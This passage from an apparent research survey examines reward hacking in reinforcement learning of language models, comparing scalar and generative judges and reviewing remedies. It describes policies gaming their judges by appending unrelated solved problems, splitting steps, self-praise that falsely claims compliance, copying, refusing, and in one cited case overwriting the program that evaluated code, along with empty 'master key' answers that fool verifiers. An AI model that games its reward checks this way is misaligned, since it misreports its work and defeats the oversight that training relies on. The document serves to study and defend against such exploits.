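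$$Y = b_0 + b_P \log P + b_R \log R + M\,(b_M + b_{MP}\log P + b_{MR}\log R)$$

*Y* is the average of a policy's five best gold-standard ratings, *P* is the size of the policy, and *R* is the size of the judge. *M* is 1 for reasoning judges and 0 for the others, which lets the two kinds of judge have different slopes.

| Fitted gain in Elo points | Non-reasoning judges | Reasoning judges |
|---|---|---|
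| Doubling the policy's size | 176 | 119 |
| Doubling the judge's size | 136 | 116 |

A lead of 136 points corresponds to winning about 69% of comparisons. The formula explains 95% of the variation, but it fits six coefficients to only 16 results, and individual results can be far from the fitted slopes. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, going from a 4- to an 8-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge added 46 points instead of 136, and going from 8 to 14 billion added another 117. Among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

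The formula describes how good a policy becomes at its best, but not when further training starts to do harm. Finding that point would require a reliable measure of how far each policy had moved during training. The surviving records of KL divergence had been smoothed, and some values are negative, which is impossible for a true divergence, so Raychev and colleagues decline to draw a curve from them.

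Their results do suggest that larger policies may peak sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best at the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at around step 130. Gao and colleagues had found that policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. Both findings may hold, since a larger policy could cover that distance in fewer steps.

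In the story experiment, the policy got better ratings when training held it less strongly to its starting point. Online DPO controls this with a setting called β, and lower values hold the policy less strongly. With a non-reasoning judge, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold-standard rating from 357 to 1,122. These runs lasted only 260 steps, so they may have ended before overoptimization began.

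Aouad and colleagues tested their law only with scalar models, but it may apply more widely, because their theory is about how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support, whatever kind of model learns from them. A generative judge can also draw on what it learned before it saw any comparisons, so the number of comparisons may limit it less.

### Comparisons with a true scalar model

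In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of a scalar reward model against a generative one. They trained Qwen3-32B to write in Chinese, once with each kind of reward model. The scalar model scored each answer on its own. The generative model read two answers together, wrote principles for judging them, critiqued them, and then scored each from 0 to 10.

The policy trained on the scalar model soon produced some answers that were largely unreadable. It also padded its answers with explanations of how well they met the request, which made up 22% of the average answer, compared with 4% for the policy trained on the generative model. On a test set scored by a separate reward model, the scalar-trained policy got 2.83 and the other got 3.84. On WritingBench, a public benchmark, the scalar-trained policy scored higher, 8.87 to 8.29, so the benchmark evidently rewarded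 some of the same faults as the scalar model.

The scalar model judged fixed answers more accurately than the generative model. It chose the better of two pieces of writing 64.7% of the time on one test set and 62.8% on another, compared with 57.5% and 54.8% for the generative model. As with verifiers, accuracy on fixed answers did not predict which judge would resist hacking during training.

This looks like strong evidence in favour of generative reward models, but the two runs differed in at least five ways:

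- **Output.** One model gave a learned number and the other wrote its scores as text.
- **Reasoning.** Only the generative model wrote a critique.
- **Comparison.** Only the generative model saw two answers at once.
- **Training data.** The scalar model learned from about 200,000 comparisons of all kinds, and the generative one from about 10,000 that concerned writing. The researchers had used a scalar model to select these for a clear difference in quality.
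- **Update rule.** The scalar run used GRPO. The generative run used a new rule that picks one of the policy's answers at random and gives every answer +1 if it beats that one and −1 if it doesn't.

The new update rule might explain much of the difference, because it omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can magnify tiny differences between scores. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) supports this explanation with image-generation runs in which a reward model scored each image separately. The scores within a group became nearly equal, and GRPO magnified the small differences that remained. As the reward rose, the images drifted towards an unnatural dark style. Replacing the scores with comparisons between images prevented the drift. If comparison alone can prevent drift in images, the benefit in the writing experiment need not come from text output or critiques.

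The gap also shrank when Jia and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to write well from examples. The policy trained with the scalar model scored 3.69 on their test set, and the one trained with the generative model scored 3.93. People compared the two policies on 166 prompts and preferred the generative model's policy on 28 and the scalar model's on 18, with 120 ties. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur almost one time in five. The severe hacking therefore appeared only in the run that started from a model without this earlier training.

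Two other studies compare rewards without measuring hacking. *SHE* (2025) added each kind of reward model to a system that judges search results in an online shop. The system scored 77.0 out of 100 without a reward model, 77.3 with a scalar one and 77.7 with a generative one, but differences this small could be due to chance. *RRC* (2026) argues that generative reward models have done worse than expected in reinforcement learning because they are good at ranking answers but are used in training to score each answer separately. Building the reward from rankings raised a policy's result on one benchmark from 35.8% to 41.3%, and on Arena-Hard-V2 from 8.0% to 11.2%. A deceptive policy had already scored far higher on Arena-Hard-V2, so a gain there is weak evidence of better answers.

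| Comparison | Text or learned number | Reasoning | Other differences | Who graded the policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier and xVerify-3B | both text | differs | size, starting model, training data | GPT-4o |
| Liu and colleagues | both text | differs | reasoning judges copied the gold standard's reasoning | gpt-oss-120b |
| Raychev and colleagues | both text | differs | imitation or GRPO | a non-reasoning Qwen3-32B |
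| Jia and colleagues | differs | differs | pairs or single answers, training data, update rule | a scalar model, and people on 166 prompts |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of producing a number instead of text. To do that, researchers could take two copies of the same language model, give one a scalar layer, have the other answer YES or NO, and train both on the same comparisons. They would use the log-odds of YES as the second model's reward and train identical policies against both models. They could then round the second model's reward to 0 or 1, or let that model reason before it answers, changing one thing at a time. People would have to grade at least some of the policies' answers.

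## What do policies exploit when the judge grades by rubric or without a reference answer?

Without a reference answer, a judge must assess whether a solution is sound or check it against written criteria, which gives the policy more to exploit. The judge may give credit for the wrong thing, the formula that adds up its scores may favour something other than good work, or the criteria may leave out part of what makes an answer good.

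### Solving a different problem

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on mathematics problems using three judges fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B, none of which had a reference answer. One judge output only Yes or No. The other two were process reward models, which check a solution step by step. One marked each step correct or incorrect before its verdict, and the other also explained each mark.

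The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fooled all three in the same way. After failing the given problem, it added an unrelated problem that it could solve, along with the solution. In one example, the correct answer was 204 minutes. The policy answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and received the full reward. Its accuracy on MATH-500 and on the AIME competition fell almost to zero.

The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps with the two judges that checked each step. With the judge that wrote only a verdict, training went smoothly until it collapsed at about step 400. Written reasoning therefore didn't prevent this exploit, although the difference in timing could be chance.

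The explaining judge could grade single solutions usefully but failed completely when a response contained two problems, so the judges' failures were not simply due to poor mathematics. In other runs, a response earned nothing if it contained more than one final answer or any text after the answer. Under this rule, the policy trained with the explaining judge averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy rewarded for matching the known correct answers.

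### Criteria that an answer only partly meets

A rubric judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and software combines the decisions. If criterion *k* has weight *w_k*, and *g_k* is 1 when the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. Their gold standard was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in each domain.

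The exploitation rate is measured every 25 training steps, over the criteria that the training judge has just begun to credit. It is the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly accepts 100 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject 65 of them, the rate is 65%.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
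| GPT-4o-mini | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | stays between 15% and 21% | stays between 19% and 28% |

*Exploitation rate during training.*

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The medical policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation.

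The rates measured early in training partly reflect chance, because a judge's random change from no to yes on a borderline criterion also counts as new credit. The increases of 26 and 12 percentage points are therefore better evidence of hacking than the starting levels. Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion probably hides some undeserved credit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the overclaim fraction, which counts every criterion that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects, whether or not the credit is new.

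Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge had erred in each of 53,447 cases, then grouped the descriptions:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion asks for two things, such as a drug and its dose, and the answer gives only one.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge infers a claim or a reason that the answer never gives.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer covers the right topic or a related concept, but not the specific point.

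The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy apparently produced more and more answers of a kind that both judges tended to overrate, rather than finding a new exploit.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell which of a judge's many preferences the policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting one preference at a time. Their system, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

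$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

A second judge sets *b* to 1 if the answer has the planted feature and to 0 if it doesn't. In the main runs α was 0.5, so an answer with the feature and a clean score of 0.4 earns 0.9, more than an answer that has a clean score of 0.8 but lacks the feature. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on either medical questions from HealthBench or instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct.

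The policy hacked the judge in six of eight settings. The researchers dated the start of hacking to when the gap between the biased and clean scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds.

| Planted preference | Training data | Hacking begins | Odds ratio | Benchmark score, clean run | Benchmark score, hacked run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or reassuring closing | HealthBench | step 68 | 1.02 | 47.4 | 43.2 |
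| Phrases such as "feel free" | HealthBench | step 91 | 0.91 | 47.4 | 44.4 |
| Words such as "empower" | VerInstruct | step 116 | 1.09 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| Three-part layout | VerInstruct | step 301 | 0.86 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | step 460 | 0.57 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | step 478 | 0.53 | 33.3 | 23.7 |

*The benchmark is HealthBench for policies trained on HealthBench, and IFBench, a test of instruction following, for those trained on VerInstruct.*

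Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. The self-praising policies ended up well below Qwen3-4B's scores before training, which were 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench. The policies that learned polite closings or "feel free" lost most of the benefit of training but still finished slightly above those scores.

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. If 10% of unsuccessful answers contain self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 5.6% of successful ones do. Within each dataset, hacking began sooner when the ratio was higher. This agrees with the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which phrases that accompanied correct work spread along with it. But each dataset has only three hacked runs, and the policy may have written some features more often than others at the start,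 which would also affect the timing.

Such a difference may explain why hacking did not appear in two settings, polite closings on VerInstruct and the three-part layout on HealthBench. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the policy rarely wrote these features there, so their exposure, in Lyu and colleagues' sense, would be low.

Hacking began earlier when the bonus was larger. For the "feel free" bias, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1. How fast a feature then spread depended more on how hard it was to write than on the size of the bonus. When told to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B included the planted words every time but produced the three-part layout only 66% of the time. In training, the share of high-scoring answers with that layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

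The clean score also comes from a language model, but when two of the researchers graded answers from 24 points in training, their grades differed from it by an average of only 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by a language model, the self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5 and the policy from the clean run scored 8.5, so anyone relying on that benchmark would have chosen the hacked policy.

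Self-praise also appears when nobody plants a bias. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counted how often policies ended their answers with a summary or self-assessment on 541 instruction-following prompts. The untrained policy did so 10 times, and one trained with a rubric-based reward called Rubric-ARM did so 133 times. Of those 133 endings, 56 included a claim that the instructions had been followed, yet the policy failed 63% of the requirements about capital letters. A policy trained with a different rubric-based reward, Rubric-RM, produced only 17 such endings, so the behavior depends on the particular reward.

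In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a policy trained to write stories for rubric rewards became more repetitive than the untrained model, with a repetition score of 13.58 against 11.51, and put stray symbols in the middle of sentences. A judge can still favor surface features when it has a reference answer. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, GPT-4o approved wrong answers with elaborate formatting even though it had the correct ones.

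### How the step scores are added up

A policy can also exploit the arithmetic that turns a judge's marks into a reward. In one version of their reward, Rahman and colleagues combined the final verdict with the share of steps marked correct:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Here *n* is the number of steps, *k* is the number marked correct, and *y* is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Suppose a solution has five steps, one of them wrong, and the judge rejects it. Its reward is 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the policy splits each of the four correct steps into four smaller ones, 16 of 17 steps are now correct and the reward rises to 0.4 × 16/17, or about 0.38, even though the solution still contains the mistake.

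GRPO's rescaling magnifies that small gain. If the judge rejects all 16 answers to a hard problem, but one earns 0.38 and the other 15 earn 0.32, the higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of 3.75.

The policy did learn to split its steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270. Both solutions were correct, so the extra steps added only length. Of the four reward formulas that Rahman and colleagues tried with the explaining judge, this one produced the least accurate policy.

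Another formula, taken from earlier work, had the opposite effect. In a solution with *K* steps, each correct step earns a reward of 1/*K* and each incorrect step −1/*K*. The training program then subtracts from each reward the mean over all steps in all answers to the problem, and divides by the standard deviation. Each token's advantage is the sum of the resulting values for its own step and all later steps.

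Suppose the policy writes two entirely correct solutions, one as a single step and the other as four steps:

| | Reward per step | After rescaling | Advantage of the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| Four steps | 0.25 | −0.5 | −2 |

The five step-level rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Training therefore makes the four-step solution less likely, although it is just as correct. The step-level rewards account for only 20% of the total advantage, but the other 80% comes from the final verdict and is zero when every answer gets the same verdict. Policies trained this way ended up putting the whole solution into one step. The judge still tried to divide that step into parts and usually marked the first part correct, so the policy could collect the reward consistently.

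The remaining step-based formula rewards only the correct steps of accepted solutions and penalizes only the incorrect steps of rejected ones. If a rejected solution has 39 steps and the judge marks one as incorrect, the formula penalizes only that step. The judge found few errors in long solutions, so solutions kept getting longer throughout training when there was no penalty on the number of steps.

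Rubrics involve a similar choice about how to combine judgments. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that fixed weights and separate decisions on each criterion can miss how criteria affect one another. If the judge instead combines the criteria itself, the final score is harder to trace to any one of them.

### What the criteria leave out

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse answer if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical policy trained with the stronger judge, using a panel of three models to compare its answers with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

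On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The panel preferred the untrained model even though the trained policy's answers were much longer, so a bias towards long answers can't explain the preference.

The likely cause is that rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Across 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that required a fact, a disclaimer or some formatting. Only 8.6% was on criteria that required the judge to check that a claim was true or that something undesirable was absent. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

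For example, a rubric might have ten equally weighted criteria, nine that check whether the answer includes a particular fact and one that checks accuracy. An answer that meets five, including accuracy, earns 0.5. If the policy adds a paragraph that covers two more of the facts but also makes a false claim, the answer gains 0.2 and loses 0.1, so it earns 0.6. If the false claim doesn't violate any criterion, the answer earns 0.7.

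The policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training, but this may not mean its answers were getting better. HealthBench is also a rubric, with 76.1% of its weight on presence criteria, so it may have rewarded the same padding. Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the balance of the criteria and retrain the policy, so the evidence that this balance is the cause is correlational. They also did not have people compare the answers' overall quality. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, policies also hacked a non-reasoning judge that used rubrics.

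The same problem arises when the reward covers only one property. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) trained policies to answer questions from source documents and rewarded answers that the sources support. A policy can earn this reward by copying, since a copied sentence is always supported. The GRPO policy's answers became shorter within the first quarter of training, and its copy share passed 70% by the halfway point, compared with roughly 40% for untrained models.

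After a penalty for copying was added, the policy learned a different exploit, which was to refuse, because a refusal makes no claim that could lack support. Three quarters of the way through training, it refused 69.3% of questions. By the end, its average reward had risen from 87.1 to 92.0, and its answers had shrunk from 74 words to 37. These runs didn't use a rubric judge, and the exploits didn't depend on mistaken verdicts. Copied text is supported by its source, so a more accurate measure of support would not have removed the incentive to copy.

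### Which of these exploits would work on a scalar model?

The exploits in this section don't fit neatly into the usual contrast, drawn in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), between Bradley-Terry models that favour length and language-model judges that single tokens can fool. Several of the exploits don't need a judge that writes text.

| Exploit | What fails | Would it work on a scalar model? |
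|---|---|---|
| Splitting or merging steps | the arithmetic | Yes, if the model scores each step and software combines the scores in the same way |
| Copying or refusing | the choice of what to reward | Yes, if the model accurately scores support and nothing else |
| Long answers full of claims | the criteria | Often, though because of a learned preference for length |
| Self-praise | what the judge credits | Yes, in at least one training run |
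| Stray symbols | what the judge credits | Probably, since some scalar models reward gibberish |
| Adding a solved problem | what the judge credits | Unknown |
| Partly meeting a criterion | what the judge credits | Not in this form, unless the model reads a rubric |

Rahman and colleagues describe their three exploits as unique to generative process reward models, but they did not train a policy against a scalar one. When a policy splits or merges steps, it exploits a formula applied after the judge has marked the steps, and that formula would work the same way on a scalar model's marks.

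In the writing experiment by Jia and colleagues, the policy trained on the scalar model wrote far more self-praise than the policy trained on the generative model, even though self-praise seems suited to a judge that reads and accepts an answer's claims about itself. A scalar model can learn from its training comparisons to give higher scores to such text without following any instruction in it.

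Long answers also score higher under both kinds of reward, for different reasons. A scalar model may favour length itself, as Wang, Tian and colleagues note. Under a rubric, each added fact can meet another criterion, so the policy can be rewarded for adding relevant material as well as words.

Partly meeting criteria and adding an extra problem to the response are the exploits most likely to depend on the judge's reading. The first works when the judge is too generous about a written criterion, so it requires a judge that applies one. The second works because the judge loses track of which question the response is supposed to answer. Xu and colleagues found that scalar models barely needed the question but did badly when given a wrong one, which doesn't show whether an added problem would mislead them too. Training a policy against a scalar model, with no rule against extra answers, would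 show whether it does.

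## Which remedies work, and do those for scalar models carry over?

Most attempts to stop reward hacking change the reward model. Researchers train it on answers it misjudges, lower its scores for unfamiliar answers, or update it as the policy changes. Remedies for judges rely mainly on extra training examples, while those for scalar models often need a graded score or access to a network's hidden states. Evidence from policy training is scarce. Only seven of the 58 studies Gupta and Joshi surveyed tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

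### Teaching a judge to reject empty answers

The 20,000 extra training examples for Master-RM were cheap to make. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini solve existing training questions step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical one is "To solve the question, we start by understanding the relationship between multiples and factors." They labelled these sentences NO, added them to the training data, and trained versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

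| | Multi-sub RM (7B) | Master-RM (7B) | Master-RM (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average FPR on ten master keys | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Worst FPR | 11.5% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Agreement with people (κ) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench | 95.0% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard | 82.5% | 84.4% | 86.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model became harder to fool without getting noticeably worse at ordinary grading. The 32-billion-parameter model's results are harder to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues did not train a model of that size without the added sentences for comparison. Almost all of both models' remaining errors are on NaturalReasoning's open-ended questions.

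The ten test keys were not in the training data, but some resemble the added sentences. The success rate of one such key, "Let's solve this problem step by step.", fell from 8.8% to zero on NaturalReasoning. The rate for a blank space, which does not resemble the added sentences, also fell, from 11.5% to 0.1%, so the model learned more than a list of openings. However, all ten keys are empty answers, like the added sentences. The audit did not include false system notices or claims that someone had checked the answer, and Zhao and colleagues leave phrases from the end of a solution, such as self-verification, to future work.

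Zhao and colleagues call the models safe to use as judges in training, but their evidence comes only from static audits, and they report no policy trained against one. The ten keys themselves would probably not spread during training, because they would rarely earn a reward. If a policy wrote one of them in 2% of its answers, with 256 answers per step and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would earn an undeserved reward about once in 195 steps. It is not known whether a policy would find some other string that earns undeserved rewards more often.

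A related repair has been tested in policy training. After half of the runs on MATH in *AdvJudge-Zero* collapsed, the researchers fine-tuned the judge on strings that their search had shown could flip its verdict. Gupta and Joshi report that this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 over ten runs, and the median from 168 to 40. It prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. The repair was enough for the strings these policies discovered, but a fresh search found others that the repaired judges still accepted on a minority of questions.

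### Training on realistic grading errors

In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built training examples from mistakes that judges make on real answers. Experts checked 5,000 graded answers and wrote down why each faulty judgment had gone wrong. The researchers grouped these reasons into more than 20 types and used them as templates. One type is a response that reaches the correct answer and then changes it to a wrong one. Training on the new examples raised the 7-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy on the researchers' own test from 84.0% to 86.4%. Adding formulas rewritten in equivalent forms raised it to 87.5%.

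CompassVerifier can also label a response "invalid" if it is cut off, garbled, endlessly repetitive or a refusal. Liu and colleagues argue that such responses need their own label because they are especially prone to reward hacking. This is plausible because policies have often collapsed into producing such responses, but the label also covers flawed questions and incomplete reference answers.

Unlike Master-RM, CompassVerifier has supplied the reward for policy training. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and several different verifiers:

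| Source of the reward | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.7% | 34.1% |
| Math-Verify, a program | 8.9% | 63.1% |
| Multi-sub RM | 17.4% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained as a judge | 19.6% | 81.6% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 21.2% | 82.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 21.2% | 83.3% |

The results show that CompassVerifier is a useful source of reward, but not that it resists hacking. The policy trained with the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B did nearly as well, so there is no sign that any policy in this experiment found an exploit that CompassVerifier's special training could have prevented. Liu and colleagues report only benchmark accuracy, not tests with master keys or a comparison of reward and true quality over time.

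Other methods use the verifier's known error rates to correct the policy's updates. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker rejected correct answers because of their format, and such a correction raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. No one has tested these corrections on an exploitable false positive, and there is little reason to expect them to help. They use average error rates, so a trick that the verifier accepts gets the same reward as an accepted honest answer.

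### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Scalar models make some of their worst errors on answers unlike their training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to detect such answers and lower their scores, an approach known as pessimism. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's hidden state for ordinary answers from the policy. The predictor does this well for familiar answers and badly for strange ones, so they subtract its error from the score:

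$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

Here *T* is the hidden state, *P* is the prediction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tested the method on best-of-*n* selection with answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions.

| Benchmark | Reward alone, best *n* | Reward alone, *n* = 512 | Penalty alone, *n* = 512 | Both, *n* = 512 |
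|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's scores, so the scores made the results worse. In one example, a wordy solution halved the wrong person's amount of laundry. The reward model ranked it first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That solution also did not follow the required answer format, so some of the gain may come from the penalty favoring correctly formatted answers.

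On GSM8K at *n* = 512, Yu and colleagues' penalty raised accuracy from 71.2% to 81.0% when the predictor imitated the reward model's hidden states, but only to 74.9% at the same strength when it imitated a random network. A predictor that was too good also worked less well, because it could reproduce the hidden states even for strange answers.

This experiment selected the best of 512 answers without training a policy. That selection gives a KL divergence of about 5.2, but the policy itself doesn't change. In training, a policy could learn to produce answers that score highly and still look familiar to the predictor.

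A judge with open weights has hidden states too, so a developer could subtract the same penalty from its expected score or its probability of "Yes". But with a 1-or-0 reward and GRPO, a moderate penalty can have no effect. Suppose the judge accepts only one of eight answers, and that answer is an exploit. If the penalty lowers its reward from 1 to 0.4 while the other seven stay at 0, its advantage is still 2.47, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in the same proportion as the reward. The penalty discourages the exploit only when it pushes the reward below that of the other seven. Rejecting every answer whose prediction error passes a threshold would avoid this problem, but would also reject unusual correct answers.

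If the judge's weights are closed, disagreement between several judges could serve as the warning sign, but judges make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models together provide only about two independent votes. They also cite a method that accounts for shared errors and neutralized two master keys, though no one has tested it in policy training. Repeated votes from a single judge can't replace votes from several judges, since they mostly repeat the same error.

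### Updating the reward model with the policy

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on. Huang and colleagues address this with R2M, which lets a scalar model use the policy's own hidden states. An added module combines those states with the reward model's summary of the answer before the final layer computes a score. After each policy update, training adjusts only this module and the final layer, which takes little compute.

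R2M needs no new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred to the lowest-scoring one and applies the Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term widens the differences between scores in a group. However, if the highest-scoring answer is an exploit, the update trains the reward model to favour the exploit even more.

In the experiments, the labels helped on balance. With Llama-3-8B as the policy, the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons fell from 72.3% to 69.2% when the researchers added the untrained module, then rose to 78.6% by the end of the run. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark graded by a language model, the policy's length-adjusted win rate was 35.6% with R2M and 29.5% with ordinary GRPO. Answers were also about 9% shorter with R2M. Updating only the final layer, without the policy's hidden states, gave a win rate of 32.0%. In runs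 with a different update rule, replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, so the states carried useful information.

Huang and colleagues present these gains as evidence of less overoptimization, but they did not test a particular exploit or track a gold-standard score during training. A better reward model would improve the policy even if hacking were not the problem, and the benchmark's grader could also miss some flaws.

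A judge that writes its verdict has no scoring layer to adjust, and a yes/no judge often gives a whole group the same verdict, so there is no best and worst answer to compare. The nearest equivalent is to fine-tune the judge periodically on the policy's latest answers. People or a trusted checker would have to supply the labels, because the judge would label any exploit it accepts as correct.

Developers can also use the policy's hidden states to reduce hacking without changing the judge. Gupta and Joshi trained Phi-4-mini in a setting where it could earn reward by overwriting the program that evaluated its code. They identified a direction in its hidden states that tracked this behavior and reduced the advantage of answers that scored highly on it. The share of hacked answers fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of coding problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. This method doesn't depend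 on how the reward model produces its score, so it might also work with a judge, but they tested it on only one exploit and without a judge.

### Searching for a reward model's errors

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses a scalar model's own scores to find answers that it misjudges. The method, REFORM, uses one policy that writes good answers and another that writes bad ones. At each token, it takes the policy's most likely continuations and picks the one that the reward model scores lowest for a good answer, or highest for a bad answer, while keeping the text fluent. If a new good answer scores below the original bad one, or a new bad answer scores above the original good one, REFORM adds the pair to the training data in the correct order.

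The researchers applied this to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which enlarged one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, and retrained the reward model. They tested it on answers with added padding, repeated phrases, capital letters or misspellings. On average, these changes reduced its accuracy less than before retraining, although it did slightly worse on capital letters. Accuracy on unchanged answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, or by about three and nine of the 512 test pairs in each.

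Pathmanathan and Huang also used the new reward model for best-of-16 selection, PPO and DPO. A Gemini model rated the resulting answers as no more harmful than those obtained with the original reward model, and sometimes less harmful. However, the PPO runs stopped early, which protects against overoptimization, so they don't show what would happen under strong optimization pressure. Pathmanathan and Huang say that a search through text can't find every failure, and they don't claim general robustness.

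REFORM requires a reward model that can give a graded score to an unfinished answer. A yes/no judge with open weights can do this, because its log-odds of YES behave like a scalar score. The search takes much more compute if the judge reasons first. With ten candidates per token, a 100-token answer requires 1,000 scores, and averaging each score over 32 samples of reasoning would require 32,000 scoring runs. If the judge returns only a verdict, the search has to use trial and error, keeping the bad answers that the judge accepts.

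| Remedy | What it needs | What it was tested on | Policy training? | Equivalent for a text-writing judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master-RM | first sentences labelled NO | ten empty answers | no, static audit only | already a judge |
| Fine-tuning on discovered strings | a search for strings that flip the verdict | strings found by search and by the policy | yes | already a judge |
| CompassVerifier | expert notes on grading errors | ordinary and invalid answers | yes, but no test for hacking | already a judge |
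| Pessimism | graded score and hidden states | overrated answers among 512 | no, selection only | penalty on a graded score, or disagreement between judges |
| R2M | scoring layer and the policy's hidden states | general answer quality | yes, but no test of a specific exploit | fine-tuning on new answers with trusted labels |
| REFORM | graded scores for unfinished answers | padding, repetition, capitals, misspellings | yes, with early stopping in PPO | log-odds of YES, or trial and error |

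### Patching flaws or auditing the judge and policy together

Master-RM and REFORM both patch the reward model before anyone knows which policy will train against it, so one patched model can be used in many training runs. But there are far more possible exploits than training examples, and testing the model on exploits similar to those examples gives little evidence about the rest. Even demanding static tests can mislead. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes GRPO runs on competition mathematics in which process reward models supplied the reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, one of these models had resisted gradient-based attacks, yet the policy still hacked it. In one run, rewording the policy's answers removed 43% of the gain in reward.

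The alternative is to measure each pattern's exposure for a particular policy and judge, as Lyu and colleagues did, and patch the patterns with the highest exposure. One patch is unlikely to be enough, since their policies soon learned another exploit when the first was blocked. A developer would have to patch every pattern with high exposure and then repeat the audit.

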